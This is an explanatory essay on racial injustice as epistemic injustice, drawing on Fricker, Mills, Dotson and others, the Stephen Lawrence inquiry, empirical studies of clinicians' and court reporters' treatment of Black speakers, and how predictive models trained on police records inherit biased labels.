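# Racial injustice as epistemic injustice: implications for ethics and for data-driven systems

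## What it means to call racial injustice epistemic

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and an epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, a person who can know things, interpret them and inform others. McGlynn's *Epistemic Injustice* (2025) explains that it occurs when others fail to believe or understand a person properly because of factors like prejudice and ignorance. Many philosophers hold that racial injustice works partly in this way, through whose word people believe, which experiences have names, and what a society avoids knowing about itself. Their arguments matter for ethics because they add to what people can owe one another. They also matter for computer systems that learn from old records, because those records often reflect somebody's judgement about whom to believe.

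### The case of Duwayne Brooks

In April 1993 a gang of young white men stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a Black eighteen-year-old, to death in Eltham, south-east London. Lawrence had been waiting for a bus with a friend, Duwayne Brooks, who is also Black and who told the police what he had seen. A public inquiry under Sir William Macpherson, a retired judge, later found that the officers had not concentrated on Brooks or followed up his information energetically. Nobody suggested that he join the search of the area, although he knew where the attackers had last been, and nobody seems to have properly accepted that he was telling the truth. The inquiry's report, quoted in The Independent, concluded that the police had stereotyped Brooks as a hostile and agitated young black man "who could not be expected to help", and that they would not have treated a young white man the same way.

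The practical harm may have been large. Brooks described a fair-haired attacker, but the Metropolitan Police did not share the description with all of its investigators. It fitted Matthew White. The BBC named him as a suspect in its report *Stephen Lawrence* in 2023, two years after he died. A court had convicted two other men in 2012. It is uncertain whether a better investigation would have led to White's conviction too, since prosecutors twice saw no realistic prospect of it.

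But even if the police had caught every attacker that week by some other route, they would still have wronged Brooks. He was offering what he knew, and they treated him as someone who had no knowledge to give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, philosophers count this as a harm in itself because giving and sharing knowledge is central to being human. A hearer who refuses to treat someone as capable of it therefore injures that person, whatever happens afterwards.

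Disbelief alone does not show a racial wrong. In December 2025 two officers in Southampton handcuffed Henry Nowak, a white eighteen-year-old, as he lay dying, although he told them that he had been stabbed and could not breathe. His killer had falsely accused him of a racist assault, according to the Associated Press' *UK police who arrested teenage stabbing victim as he lay dying* (2026). Police can disbelieve a true report because someone has lied to them, or because they are rushed or confused. The Brooks case counts as racial because of the inquiry's finding about why police disbelieved him. That finding is an inference, since nobody can observe how the same officers would have treated a white witness that night.

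Some ordinary words in this story have settled meanings in the literature. Testimony is telling others something, in speech or writing, in or out of court, so Brooks was already giving testimony in the street. Credibility is how competent and sincere a speaker seems. Hearers have to judge it quickly, and they rely on stereotypes, which are widely held associations between a social group and some attribute. A stereotype can be reliable, as when a patient uses one in trusting the family doctor. Prejudice, in the cases that matter here, is a judgement about a group that people maintain despite contrary evidence because of some ethically bad feeling towards that group.

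Race is a social category. Societies sort people by appearance, ancestry and culture, and the criteria shift over time. In *The Racial Contract*, the philosopher Charles Mills (1997) writes these criteria as C1, C2, C3 and leaves the list open. The sorting can have consequences even if it matches no biological division, just as a national border can keep people out though it is also a social fact.

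### Where the idea comes from

Black thinkers described this kind of wrong long before philosophers had a general name for it. José Medina (2017), in *Epistemic injustice and epistemologies of ignorance*, counts Sojourner Truth, Anna Julia Cooper and W. E. B. Du Bois among the classic authors who wrote about how a society protects some voices by silencing others. Truth was born into slavery in New York and campaigned for abolition and women's rights. She could not write, and her speeches survive only in versions that other people wrote down.

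Cooper, who was also born into slavery, became a head teacher in Washington and earned a doctorate from the Sorbonne. In *A Voice from the South* (1892), she described the American debate about race as a trial. Lawyers for both sides have analysed the Black client, whom they do not understand, and have finished summing up, but no one has heard from the Black woman. Her complaint reaches further than the Brooks case because the Black woman is never asked to testify, so she has given no testimony that the court could disbelieve.

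Du Bois, a sociologist and historian, wrote in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903) that such treatment gives the person who suffers it a "double consciousness", the sense of always seeing oneself through the eyes of a contemptuous society. He thought it also brought a kind of second sight, so the people whom a society discounts may see things about it that others miss. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins extended the argument to institutions. She argued that universities and other bodies that certify knowledge use standards set by elite white men and undervalue what Black women know from experience.

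Mills examined the people doing the discounting. *The Racial Contract* argues that the modern world was shaped by an agreement among white people to rule everyone else, not by the contract among free and equal persons that political philosophers often picture. That agreement included an agreement to "misinterpret the world". Ten years later, Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gave the general problem its name and divided it into two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot understand or communicate an experience because their group was kept out of shaping the shared concepts.

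The term "epistemic injustice" gave rise to a field, and by 2017 Collins, Mills and Fricker all had chapters in *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice*, edited by Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus. But the philosopher Kristie Dotson has pointed out that a definition can exclude important contributions. Fricker's concept also covers more than racial injustice. One of the main examples in Fricker's book is a white woman whose suspicions a man dismisses as female intuition. So we cannot tell from the concept alone how much of *racial* injustice is a matter of knowledge.

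### Three claims of different strength

The claim that racial injustice is epistemic can be read in at least three ways. The effects claim is that racial injustice damages what people know and can find out. The means claim is that epistemic wrongs help sustain racial injustice. The foundation claim is that racial injustice is fundamentally epistemic, so that wealth gaps and police violence result from failures to know and to believe.

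The claim that racial injustice has epistemic effects is hard to deny. Segregation directly restricted access to knowledge. Mary Jackson, whose story the film *Hidden Figures* tells, could not become an engineer at NASA without classes that only a white school offered, and she had to petition to attend. Bayruns García (2021) argues more broadly in *Racial Injustice and Information Flow* that systemic injustice affects whether people form accurate beliefs. Someone could accept all of this and still think of ignorance as one more harm of racial injustice, alongside poor health.

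The means claim is that epistemic damage helps sustain racial injustice. Mills defends it most clearly. He argues that white misunderstanding of race is "in no way accidental", because conquest and slavery needed people who could take part without seeing what they were part of. This need not involve a conspiracy. Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, reads Mills's racial contract as a way of saying that racism functions as if someone had designed it, even if it grew out of complex and contingent events.

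Something like the means claim has also entered official language. Macpherson's 1999 report found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist, and defined institutional racism as an organisation's collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. The failure works through "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness and racist stereotyping", as quoted in Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 20 Nov 2025* (2025), and most of these are ways of failing to know.

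Such failures could sustain themselves. If officers discount Black witnesses, they solve fewer crimes against Black victims, and people who expect disbelief stop coming forward, which leaves the police with even less evidence. Overton (2026), in *UK capital's cold murder cases reveal a deadly racial disparity*, reviewed a decade of unsolved London murders for Action on Armed Violence. Cases were far more likely to stay unsolved when the victim was a young Black man, and Overton raises trust in the police and witness cooperation as possible reasons. These findings are consistent with the feedback loop but don't establish it. Killings with firearms were also far more likely to stay unsolved, so some of the racial gap may come from the type of killing.

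Few people defend the foundation claim without qualification. The philosopher Tommie Shelby comes close, calling racism "fundamentally a type of ideology", by which he means a set of misleading beliefs and implicit attitudes about races whose wide acceptance helps keep unjust social relations in place. But Shelby also says that racism is first and foremost a problem of social injustice, where basic liberty, vital resources and access to jobs are at stake. The essay *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* also leans towards the claim, arguing that better distribution of resources will not be enough while a society's basic concepts stay the same. It gives the example of "all men are created equal", which in 1776 meant white men with property. But saying that redistribution is not enough claims less than saying that concepts are the foundation of racial injustice.

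The materialist objection is that wealth, housing and force are not matters of belief. Mills raises it himself in *The Racial Contract*, where he grants that white people also gain political influence and a psychic reward from the arrangement, but states that "the bottom line is material advantage". He cites figures for the United States in 1988, when black households earned 62 cents for every dollar that white households earned. The wealth gap was much wider, with a median net worth of $43,800 for white households and $3,700 for black ones. Wealth passes from parents to children, so this gap would have remained even if every American had suddenly acquired accurate beliefs about race and lost all prejudice.

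Haslanger argues that racist beliefs alone cannot explain racial inequality, because the beliefs themselves need explaining. People form them largely from what they see around them. They see toxic waste in poor Black neighbourhoods and good schools in white suburbs, and they draw conclusions about who deserves what. Explaining the inequality by the beliefs alone is like explaining a room's steady temperature by the thermostat setting and ignoring the furnace. Unjust outcomes can also arise without any bad belief. Haslanger imagines a city that builds six public swimming pools and, for egalitarian reasons, spaces them evenly across the map. Most of the poor live in crowded towers in the south-east corner, while many of the wealthy households to the north have their own pools. The even spacing therefore leaves too few pools for the people who most need them.

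A defender of the foundation claim can reply that practices depend on ideas. A bank, for example, cannot refuse a mortgage without some notion of a bad risk. Haslanger agrees with much of this, and holds that shared concepts and social meanings guide what people do, often without their thinking about it. But on Haslanger's account, meanings and material conditions keep reshaping one another, so neither is the foundation. This seems right, and it counts against the foundation claim but not the means claim. It also limits how much change to expect from better beliefs. Shelby predicts only that if people widely recognised the errors in an ideology, the domination it supports would, other things being equal, become less stable. Haslanger warns that other things tend not to stay equal, because a hierarchy under pressure in one place adjusts in another, as slavery gave way to legal segregation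 and segregation to mass imprisonment.

### How a predictive model is built

If epistemic wrongs help racial injustice to persist, it matters that written records can preserve them. Organisations now build predictive models from such records.

Suppose a police force wants to know which new crime reports deserve a detective's time. It gathers several thousand old case files. From each file it takes the inputs, which are facts available when the report came in, such as the offence, the postcode and whether a witness described anyone. It also takes a recorded label, which is 1 if the case ended in a charge and 0 if it didn't. To train a simple model, a program gives every input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs for each old case, converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and compares that number with the label. It adjusts the weights to bring the numbers closer to the labels, and repeats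 this many times. Larger models use more complicated arithmetic for the same purpose.

When a new report arrives, the model applies its trained weights to produce a score. A score of 0.2 means that about one in five such cases can be expected to end in a charge, if future cases resemble those in the files. People choose the rule that turns scores into decisions, for instance that no report scoring under 0.3 is assigned a detective.

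Nothing in this procedure checks the labels. The force wants to know which crimes a competent investigation could solve, but its files record only which ones its officers did solve. Suppose the files hold 100 reports from white witnesses and 100 from Black witnesses, that the two groups can be told apart in the records only by postcode, and that good detective work could have solved 40 cases in each. Officers follow up all 40 solvable reports from the white witnesses and bring 40 charges, but they dismiss half of those from the Black witnesses and bring 20. The model will then score the first kind of report at 0.4 and the second at 0.2, and under the rule above, no detective will look at another report of the second kind. The scores match the files exactly, and no file contains a false entry, since the dismissed cases did end without a charge. The mistake is to treat the labels as facts about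 the crimes alone, when they also depend on how the police responded.

Sometimes the entry itself is false. After Lawrence's murder, a relative of Matthew White tried to speak to the police. Someone recorded this incorrectly in the police database, and detectives did not pursue the lead. Lord Sentamu, who had advised the Macpherson inquiry, told the BBC that the entry had misled the inquiry too. The BBC does not trace the mistake to race, and it may have been carelessness. Either way, everyone who later relied on the database inherited the error. In 2000 another witness told the police that White had admitted to being part of the attack. The relative had heard White admit to being there and could have supported this account, but the police did not trace the relative until about twenty years after the murder.

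## When race changes how far a speaker is believed

The Macpherson inquiry concluded that the police gave Duwayne Brooks's account less belief than it deserved, and that they did so because of a racial stereotype. Someone could accept the first conclusion and doubt the second, but a charge of testimonial injustice requires both. In the chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) defines the central case as one in which a speaker "receives a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer".

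### What the definition requires

A speaker has a credibility deficit when a hearer believes them less than the evidence warrants. Fricker holds that hearers ought to match their belief in a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, so a known liar whom nobody believes has no deficit. The deficit can be small. In Fricker's view, prejudice seldom makes a hearer reject something plainly believable, but it can push a speaker's credibility below the level at which the hearer would have accepted the claim. Suppose a detective follows up a lead only when at least 70% confident in it. The evidence about a witness supports 75% confidence, but prejudice lowers the detective's confidence to 65%. The detective drops the lead without ever having thought that the witness was lying.

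The prejudice must concern the speaker's social identity. Fricker imagines science journal referees who are dogmatically opposed to a research method and give too little credibility to authors who use it. This is unjust, but the harm is limited to those authors' careers. Racial prejudice affects people across education, work, politics and the courts. Fricker calls injustice caused by this kind of prejudice systematic, and injustice like the referees' incidental. Incidental injustice can still ruin someone's life if it happens often enough.

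Prejudice also involves resistance to counter-evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's case of Solomon, a boy who grows up in a small rural community believing that women are worse than men at abstract thought. Nothing he encounters there contradicts this belief. Then he goes to university and studies with very capable women. If he still keeps the belief, he is irrational, and Fricker thinks he now does women an injustice when he discounts what they say. His belief was just as false before he left home, but Fricker thinks it showed no ethical flaw then. So two hearers can give the same speaker equally low credibility while only one commits an injustice, depending on what each has had the chance to learn.

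Fricker argues that stereotypes work partly through shared images, which can affect people's judgement even when they sincerely reject the stereotype. Asking hearers what they believe is therefore not enough to tell which of them are prejudiced.

### Tom Robinson's trial

Fricker's main racial example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young Black man, Tom Robinson, stands trial for raping Mayella Ewell, who is white. The defence lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat Ewell led with the left fist. Robinson's left arm has been disabled since boyhood. He tells the court that he used to help Ewell with odd jobs and that he ran from the house on the day of the alleged rape. The all-white jury finds him guilty.

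The credibility deficit is plain, since the physical evidence supports Robinson. In his closing speech, Finch describes the prejudice as the assumption that all Black people lie and that no Black man can be trusted around white women. The jurors apply this assumption to Robinson even though they have just heard strong evidence against doing so.

It is harder to show that the jurors convict Robinson *because* they disbelieve him. Jurors who privately believed him but convicted him to please their neighbours would do him a terrible injustice, but not a testimonial one, because they would have accepted his word. Fricker therefore insists that these jurors sincerely think him guilty, and points to a line that Finch seems to murmur as he turns away from them: "In the name of God, believe him." Finch would have no reason to ask this if he thought they lacked only the courage to acquit.

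When the prosecutor asks Robinson why he did Ewell's chores for nothing, he answers honestly that he "felt right sorry for her", and this badly damages his case. Fricker explains that an ideology of white superiority cannot accommodate a Black man who pities a white woman, so the jurors hear his sympathy as presumption. Munroe (2016), in *Testimonial injustice and prescriptive credibility deficits*, argues that Fricker relies on an older psychology of stereotypes, and that people also lose credibility when they defy a stereotype, through a kind of backlash. This general account seems to fit Robinson's case. If so, he loses credibility for belonging to a group that the jurors think dishonest, and then loses more for not behaving as they think its members should.

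The example is clear because Lee invented it. Readers know that Robinson is innocent, what the jurors heard and roughly what they were thinking, whereas nobody knows all of this about a real trial.

### Error without prejudice

Hearers also underrate speakers by mistake. Fricker describes an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a theory in her field, she gives his opinion less weight than a colleague's. In fact he is also an ethicist, but works in a medical department. According to Fricker, he has a credibility deficit but has suffered no testimonial injustice, because the deficit has no ethically bad cause. Fricker says the same even if the search was hopelessly careless, since a stupid mistake does not insult him as a knower.

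This seems right for a single mistake but is less convincing for a pattern. If an officer takes careless notes only when the witness is Black, the carelessness needs explaining, and prejudice is an obvious candidate.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has a more basic objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia summarises. People tend to favour groups they belong to, and people who mix often come to see the world in similar ways. Neither tendency requires hostility. But in a segregated society where one race holds most positions of authority, the people in those positions tend to trust each other and discount what everyone else says, so an existing disadvantage spreads to new areas. Anderson calls this a structural form of testimonial injustice, so she looks for remedies in institutions as well as individuals.

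Fricker's definition excludes such cases because they can occur without any hearer being prejudiced. The choice between the two views affects what a researcher has to prove. Suppose white doctors believe Black patients less only because they have rarely lived among Black people and misread how these patients describe pain. On Fricker's account, each doctor may have made an innocent error, while on Anderson's, the patients have suffered an injustice.

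### Speakers who never get a hearing

Robinson was at least able to testify, but in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), Kristie Dotson describes two ways in which members of oppressed groups lose the chance to tell anyone what they know.

Testimonial quieting happens when an audience does not recognise the speaker as a knower. Dotson draws on Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that hearers see Black women through stigmatising images and so fail to notice their competence. This differs from ordinary disbelief, in which a hearer who suspects a witness of lying still treats their word as worth weighing. Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, suggests that the most harmful cases may be those where hearers make no assessment at all, because they regard members of a despised racial group as incapable of knowing anything.

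Davis (2021) recounts a real, everyday example in *A Tale of Two Injustices*. Lina is the only woman and the only student of colour in a philosophy discussion group. She suggests several times that the group look at page 45. The others ignore her until one student says that nobody should read too much into a single passage. Ten minutes later, a white male student announces that he has found something important on page 45, and the whole group turns to it.

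In testimonial smothering, speakers cut short their own testimony because they expect the audience to misunderstand it. Joly Chock and Matheson set out Dotson's three conditions for this in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*. First, the testimony must be risky, meaning that an audience could easily misunderstand it and form harmful false beliefs. Second, the audience must have given the speaker reason to think it will not understand. Third, the audience's failure to understand must come, or appear to come, from pernicious ignorance, a predictable gap in knowledge that harms others in the circumstances.

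Dotson illustrates the risk with domestic violence. If a Black woman reports it, her hearers may take the report as confirmation that Black men are violent, so she faces pressure to say nothing. For the other two conditions, Dotson uses an encounter that the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin described. A white woman asked Harvin how raising Black sons differed from raising white ones, but her tone suggested that Harvin was making something out of nothing, and Harvin concluded that an explanation would be wasted.

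Joly Chock and Matheson also argue that smothering is a permissible kind of paternalism, because the speaker protects the audience from false beliefs without consulting it. That may justify the speaker's choice, but it is an odd description of the typical motive. Someone who keeps quiet about violence at home is more likely to be protecting herself and her community. In *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts*, Warman (2021) argues that smothering may help explain why ill people with a history of domestic abuse do not tell clinicians about it.

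Measuring testimonial injustice by how often hearers reject what people of each race tell them misses both quieting and smothering. Suppose that 200 Black and 200 white witnesses know something useful about crimes in a city. Of the white witnesses, 190 give statements, and the police reject 19 of them. Of the Black witnesses, the police never think of asking 60, and another 40 stay silent because they expect no one to understand. The remaining 100 give statements, and the police reject 10. The rejection rate is 10% for both groups, but the police have accepted 171 accounts from white witnesses and only 90 from Black witnesses.

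Silence can even make the rate look better. If the 40 silent witnesses had spoken and the police had rejected every one, the rate for Black witnesses would have been 50 in 140, or about 36%. To correct for this, a researcher would have to start from everyone who had something to say, not just the statements on file. This is difficult because the researcher would have to find the people who stayed silent and ask them why, since people also stay silent because they fear reprisals or want to avoid trouble.

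### Whether being believed too much can be an injustice

Fricker considers credibility excess but mostly sets it aside. One reason is that credibility, unlike land or food, is not scarce, so it doesn't raise questions of fair shares. A hearer can believe any number of truthful speakers. Another reason is that being believed too much doesn't normally insult anyone as a knower. In Fricker's example, patients credit a family doctor with specialist knowledge she lacks, which puts her in an awkward position but hardly shows disrespect for her as a knower. Fricker allows one exception, for a man from a ruling elite whom everyone has flattered since childhood, until he is too arrogant to learn. The accumulated flattery has wronged him as a knower, though no single instance of it did.

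José Medina agrees that credibility is not a scarce good, but he argues in a 2011 article that it is "comparative and contrastive", so when hearers treat some people as especially trustworthy, they implicitly treat others as less so. Charles Mills cited an example from German South-West Africa, where white settlers once demanded that the courts require seven African witnesses to outweigh a single white one. The rule set the credibility of Africans and Europeans relative to each other, so it would be artificial to ask whether it gave Africans too little or Europeans too much. Medina reads *To Kill a Mockingbird* in a similar way. The jury heard two conflicting stories and could not believe Ewell without disbelieving Robinson.

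Emmalon Davis's *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* (2016) examines excess credibility given to marginalised speakers themselves. In one example, American students stuck on an algebra problem turn to an Asian American student nearby because they have heard that Asian Americans are good at mathematics. Although the stereotype sounds like a compliment, they chose the student as an interchangeable member of a group, knowing nothing about that person's ability.

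Davis's other main example is the token spokesperson. A Black woman is the only student of colour in a seminar on an article about Black men. When the discussion slows, the professor turns to her and asks what her experience has been. She isn't a Black man and may not have finished the article. Davis calls this compulsory representation, which happens when a group welcomes someone's contributions only as the voice of a social category. The professor includes her in the conversation but treats her as interchangeable with anyone else who looks like her.

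Lackey gives a case in which the insult is more direct. People in a conversation turn to a Black man as the expert on drugs simply because he is Black. They credit him with more knowledge than they have reason to, and he may rightly be horrified. The case seems to contradict Fricker's claim that excess credibility does not insult a speaker as a knower, and the insult does not depend on repeated incidents.

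Hearers can also give themselves too much credibility. Lackey imagines male scientists who don't underrate their female colleagues and correctly judge them to be reliable, but never accept what they say because they always consider themselves more reliable. Luzzi (2023) likewise argues that speakers can suffer testimonial injustice even when they receive all the credibility they are due. The same could happen between races, and a survey asking white professionals to rate the competence of Black colleagues would not detect it.

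Confessions are the most consequential example. Lackey (2020) reports in *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice* that DNA evidence had by then cleared 367 convicted people in the United States since 1989, and that 28% of those cases involved a false confession. Juan Rivera, a nineteen-year-old former special education student in Illinois, confessed falsely to the rape and murder of an eleven-year-old girl. Detectives questioned him for four days, and he denied everything until around midnight on the fourth. Early the next morning jail staff saw him beating his head against the wall of his cell, and within a few hours he signed a confession that investigators had typed. It contained so many errors that they questioned him again and obtained a better one. Two juries convicted him before DNA tests showed that semen from the scene was not his, and a third convicted him afterward. He spent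 nineteen years in prison.

Lackey uses this case to answer the point about scarcity. Rivera both confessed and denied his guilt, and he could not have been mistaken about which was true. Anyone who believed the confession had to disbelieve the denials, so credibility was limited after all, though it was divided between one man's statements at different times. Lackey adds that the excess credibility given to the confession was itself a wrong, because the state treated Rivera as a source of knowledge only when interrogators had worn down his capacity to decide what to say. Similarly, the courts of ancient Athens generally admitted enslaved people's testimony only if it had been extracted by torture.

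Most of Rivera's complaint is that no one believed his denials, and a defender of Fricker could reply that this is a credibility deficit. But that reply leaves out why the denials failed. The jurors relied on Rivera's word to convict him, so they need not have had a low opinion of his honesty in general. A theory that looks only for deficits leaves unexplained why they gave one of his statements so much weight.

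Such cases may not be racial. Lackey points out that people outside underrepresented groups also make false confessions, and suggests that the relevant prejudice is often against "criminals" or "suspects". Race can add to this prejudice, but jurors' excessive trust in a confession does not show that it has. In *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, Gonzales Rose (2024) considers whether other witnesses in criminal trials are also believed too much.

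The critics are right about settings where accounts compete, such as courts. Fricker's view still holds for the family doctor, whose patients wrong no one by trusting her too much. Davis's cases are somewhat different. They seem wrong because people treat a person as a specimen, which would be wrong even if their guess about the person's knowledge were correct.

### Doubt in medical notes

To identify testimonial injustice outside fiction, a researcher would ideally know how far a hearer believed a speaker, how far the evidence supported the speaker, and whether prejudice explains the difference. In practice, researchers mostly find signs that the hearer doubted the speaker. Medical records contain many of these signs, because doctors write down what patients tell them and choose how to phrase it. A doctor who writes "she insists she took her medication" instead of "she has taken her medication"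 reports the same statement but suggests doubt about it.

In 2021, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues published an early study of this, analysing 9,251 notes that 165 physicians had written about 3,374 patients at an academic internal medicine clinic. Notes about Black patients had 1.48 times the odds of quoting the patient and 1.25 times the odds of containing a word such as "claims" or "insists". (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) These notes also contained more phrases that present the patient's account as hearsay. Quotation marks are ambiguous evidence, because a doctor may use them to express doubt or to preserve exactly what a patient said.

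*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) excluded quotations and hearsay phrases for that reason. It also used far more data, drawing on 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients, written between 2016 and 2023 in a five-hospital health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. Reviewers first labelled 2,337 excerpts by hand to separate expressions of doubt, such as "he insists he has stopped drinking", from other uses of the same words, such as "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist". The team then trained a language model to make the same distinction, which it did with 92% accuracy.

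Expressions of doubt appeared in only 0.82% of all notes. The rate was roughly 7 per thousand notes about white patients and 11 per thousand about Black patients. The raw odds ratio for Black compared with white patients was 1.55. It fell to 1.46 after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, and to 1.29 after they also adjusted for substance use disorder, severe mental illness, the type of clinician and the department. Notes about Black patients were also less likely to call the patient a good or reliable historian (odds ratio 0.82), a medical term for someone who gives a clear account of their own symptoms.

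The results varied by type of doubt and by patient group. Doctors were more likely to question Black patients' competence (1.50) than their sincerity (1.16). Terms for drug-seeking appeared *less* often in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else, which is surprising if the familiar stereotype about drugs influenced the notes. Doctors expressed less doubt in notes about Asian patients than in notes about white patients, and there was no overall difference for Hispanic patients. A general distrust of minorities would not produce this pattern, but more specific stereotypes about each group might.

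Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, found a larger gap in a different kind of language. They searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for fifteen negative descriptors, including "aggressive", "noncompliant" and "refuse". After adjustment, Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one in their notes (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). But most of these words describe behaviour, and only "exaggerate" plainly bears on whether to believe the patient, so the study is better evidence of stigma than of disbelief. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* reports a similar disparity in maternity care, across five types of note.

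Other work makes the role of race harder to isolate. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, which doctors often treat with opioids. Most people who have it in the United States are Black. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, studied the records of 18,326 patients. Patients with the disease had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with Black patients without it, so race could not explain that difference. Their odds were about the same as those of patients with opioid use disorder. The researchers concluded that the bias may have more to do with opioids than with race. Even so, a stigma around opioids will fall heavily on Black patients if their illness requires opioids.

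None of these studies measures how much belief a patient deserved. "Poor historian" can be a fair description of someone who is confused or very ill, which is why Sun and colleagues excluded patients with dementia. Beach and colleagues adjusted for some diagnoses but not for how acutely ill each patient was. If Black patients more often arrived too sick to give a clear account, part of the gap would reflect accurate reporting. Adjusting for diagnosis can also hide prejudice. If doctors are quicker to diagnose substance use disorder in Black patients, comparing only patients with the same diagnosis removes some of the bias the researchers want to find.

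Sun and colleagues caution that negative descriptors need not reflect bias in individual clinicians, since "noncompliant" may be the habitual word for a patient who can't afford the medicine. Beach and colleagues go further, calling their result evidence of racial bias and testimonial injustice and describing the explicit words they counted as the tip of an iceberg. The gap is too large to be chance, and it fits what Black patients report about being dismissed. But adjusting for a list of known factors shows only that those factors do not explain the gap.

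There is better evidence about how the words affect later readers. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anna Goddu and colleagues showed medical providers a note about a hypothetical patient. Those who read a version with stigmatising language thought worse of the patient and planned less aggressive treatment for the patient's pain. So one doctor's doubt can influence the next doctor, and possibly a model trained on the notes.

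### Jurors and court reporters

Experiments can isolate the effect of race. In a mock-juror study, volunteers read or watch the same trial, and the researchers vary only the defendant's race. They assign volunteers to versions at random, so any reliable difference in verdicts must come from race.

The differences are small and inconsistent. Mazzella and Feingold combined the existing experiments in 1994 and found no overall effect of the defendant's race on judgements of guilt. In *Racial Bias in Mock Juror Decision-Making*, Mitchell, Haw and colleagues (2005) tested instead whether jurors were harsher towards defendants of a race other than their own. Across 34 studies with 7,397 participants, they found a difference in verdicts of about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to conviction rates of 52% and 48%. The difference in sentences was about twice as large.

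These results count against the idea that present-day jurors generally behave like the jury in Maycomb, but they do not rule out a serious problem. Volunteers who notice that a study is about race may be on their guard, and Sommers and Ellsworth found in 2001 that white mock jurors treated a Black defendant more harshly when the trial did not make race an issue. An effect that is small on average can also be large in close cases. Most importantly, verdicts do not measure credibility, since jurors may believe a defendant's account and still convict, and many defendants never testify. An experiment on testimonial injustice would keep the testimony the same, vary the speaker's race, and ask jurors how far they believed it.

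All such experiments rest on the assumption that the words reach the jurors intact. For speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar and pronunciation, even the official record may be inaccurate. In *Testifying while Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) played 83 recorded sentences in the dialect to 27 Philadelphia court reporters and asked them to transcribe and then paraphrase each one. Court reporters need at least 95% accuracy for certification, but these reporters transcribed only 83% of the words and 60% of the sentences correctly. About a third of their paraphrases were accurate. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did what, or when or where they did it.

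The reporters heard isolated sentences without the context of a case, so the error rate in a real courtroom could be lower. The study also does not show that the reporters were prejudiced. Certification tests do not cover the dialect, and Philadelphia is segregated enough that many reporters may seldom hear it outside work. Fricker would probably class most of their mistakes as innocent, while Anderson could point to the segregation behind them. The speaker is in much the same position either way. One reporter heard "he don't be in that neighborhood" and wrote "we going to be in this neighborhood". An appeal judge who relied on that transcript could disbelieve the witness because the reporter's error made their testimony seem inconsistent.

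## Missing concepts and refused concepts

Hearers can also fail a witness whom they hear clearly and believe to be honest, because they lack the concept to make sense of what the witness describes. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, from the Greek word for interpreting. In her 2007 definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of a person's social experience is "obscured from collective understanding" because of a structural prejudice in the concepts people share.

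### What counts as a gap

The standard example of a missing concept involves sexual harassment rather than race. In 1974 Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant at Cornell University, left her job because a professor would not stop touching her. In Clanchy's (2026) retelling in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, Wood applied for unemployment benefits but could not explain to an official why she had resigned. She said only that her reasons were "personal", and the official rejected her claim. She then turned to a feminist group, and at one of its meetings the women came up with the term "sexual harassment".

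Clanchy, following the philosopher Rachel Fraser, explains that a concept fits an experience when the hearer draws the right conclusions from it. On this account, telling the official that the professor flirted too much would not have helped Wood, because few officials in 1974 would have concluded from "flirting" that she had suffered a serious wrong.

A missing concept is an injustice only if a group's exclusion helped cause the gap and the gap harms that group. A patient whose disease no doctor has yet identified also struggles to explain what is wrong, but may simply be unlucky. In Wood's case, the concept was missing at least partly because women had little say in journalism, law, politics and universities, where people make and spread concepts. Fricker calls this kind of exclusion hermeneutical marginalisation. The professor lacked the concept too, but this did him no comparable harm.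 Fricker compares this to a state that provides free healthcare but no dental care, where nobody gets free dentistry but only people who cannot pay for a dentist suffer.

### Police stops before and after "racial profiling"

Suppose police stop a Black driver nine times in a year. Each time, the officer gives a lawful reason, such as a worn tyre or a late signal. The driver complains that the police are picking on him. The complaints board looks for an officer with a grudge, finds nine officers who each gave a different reason, and closes the file.

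The driver needs a concept for the whole pattern of stops. "Racial profiling" means that police treat race as a ground for suspicion, and investigators usually detect it by comparing the people officers stop with the people who use the road. After the term became common in the United States in the late 1990s, a driver with the same nine stops could complain of racial profiling and direct the board to the force's figures. The figures might not support him, since the police may stop everyone with worn tyres on that road, but somebody could at least investigate his claim.

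Before the term was common, the driver might have been puzzled himself and put the stops down to bad luck. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, calls this the maximal case of hermeneutical injustice, in which even the sufferer cannot make proper sense of the experience. At the other extreme is a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, an educated white man whom a religious fanatic is stalking. He could explain his situation to almost anyone except the police, whose form has no box for it. (Machines that classify people can create a similar problem.)

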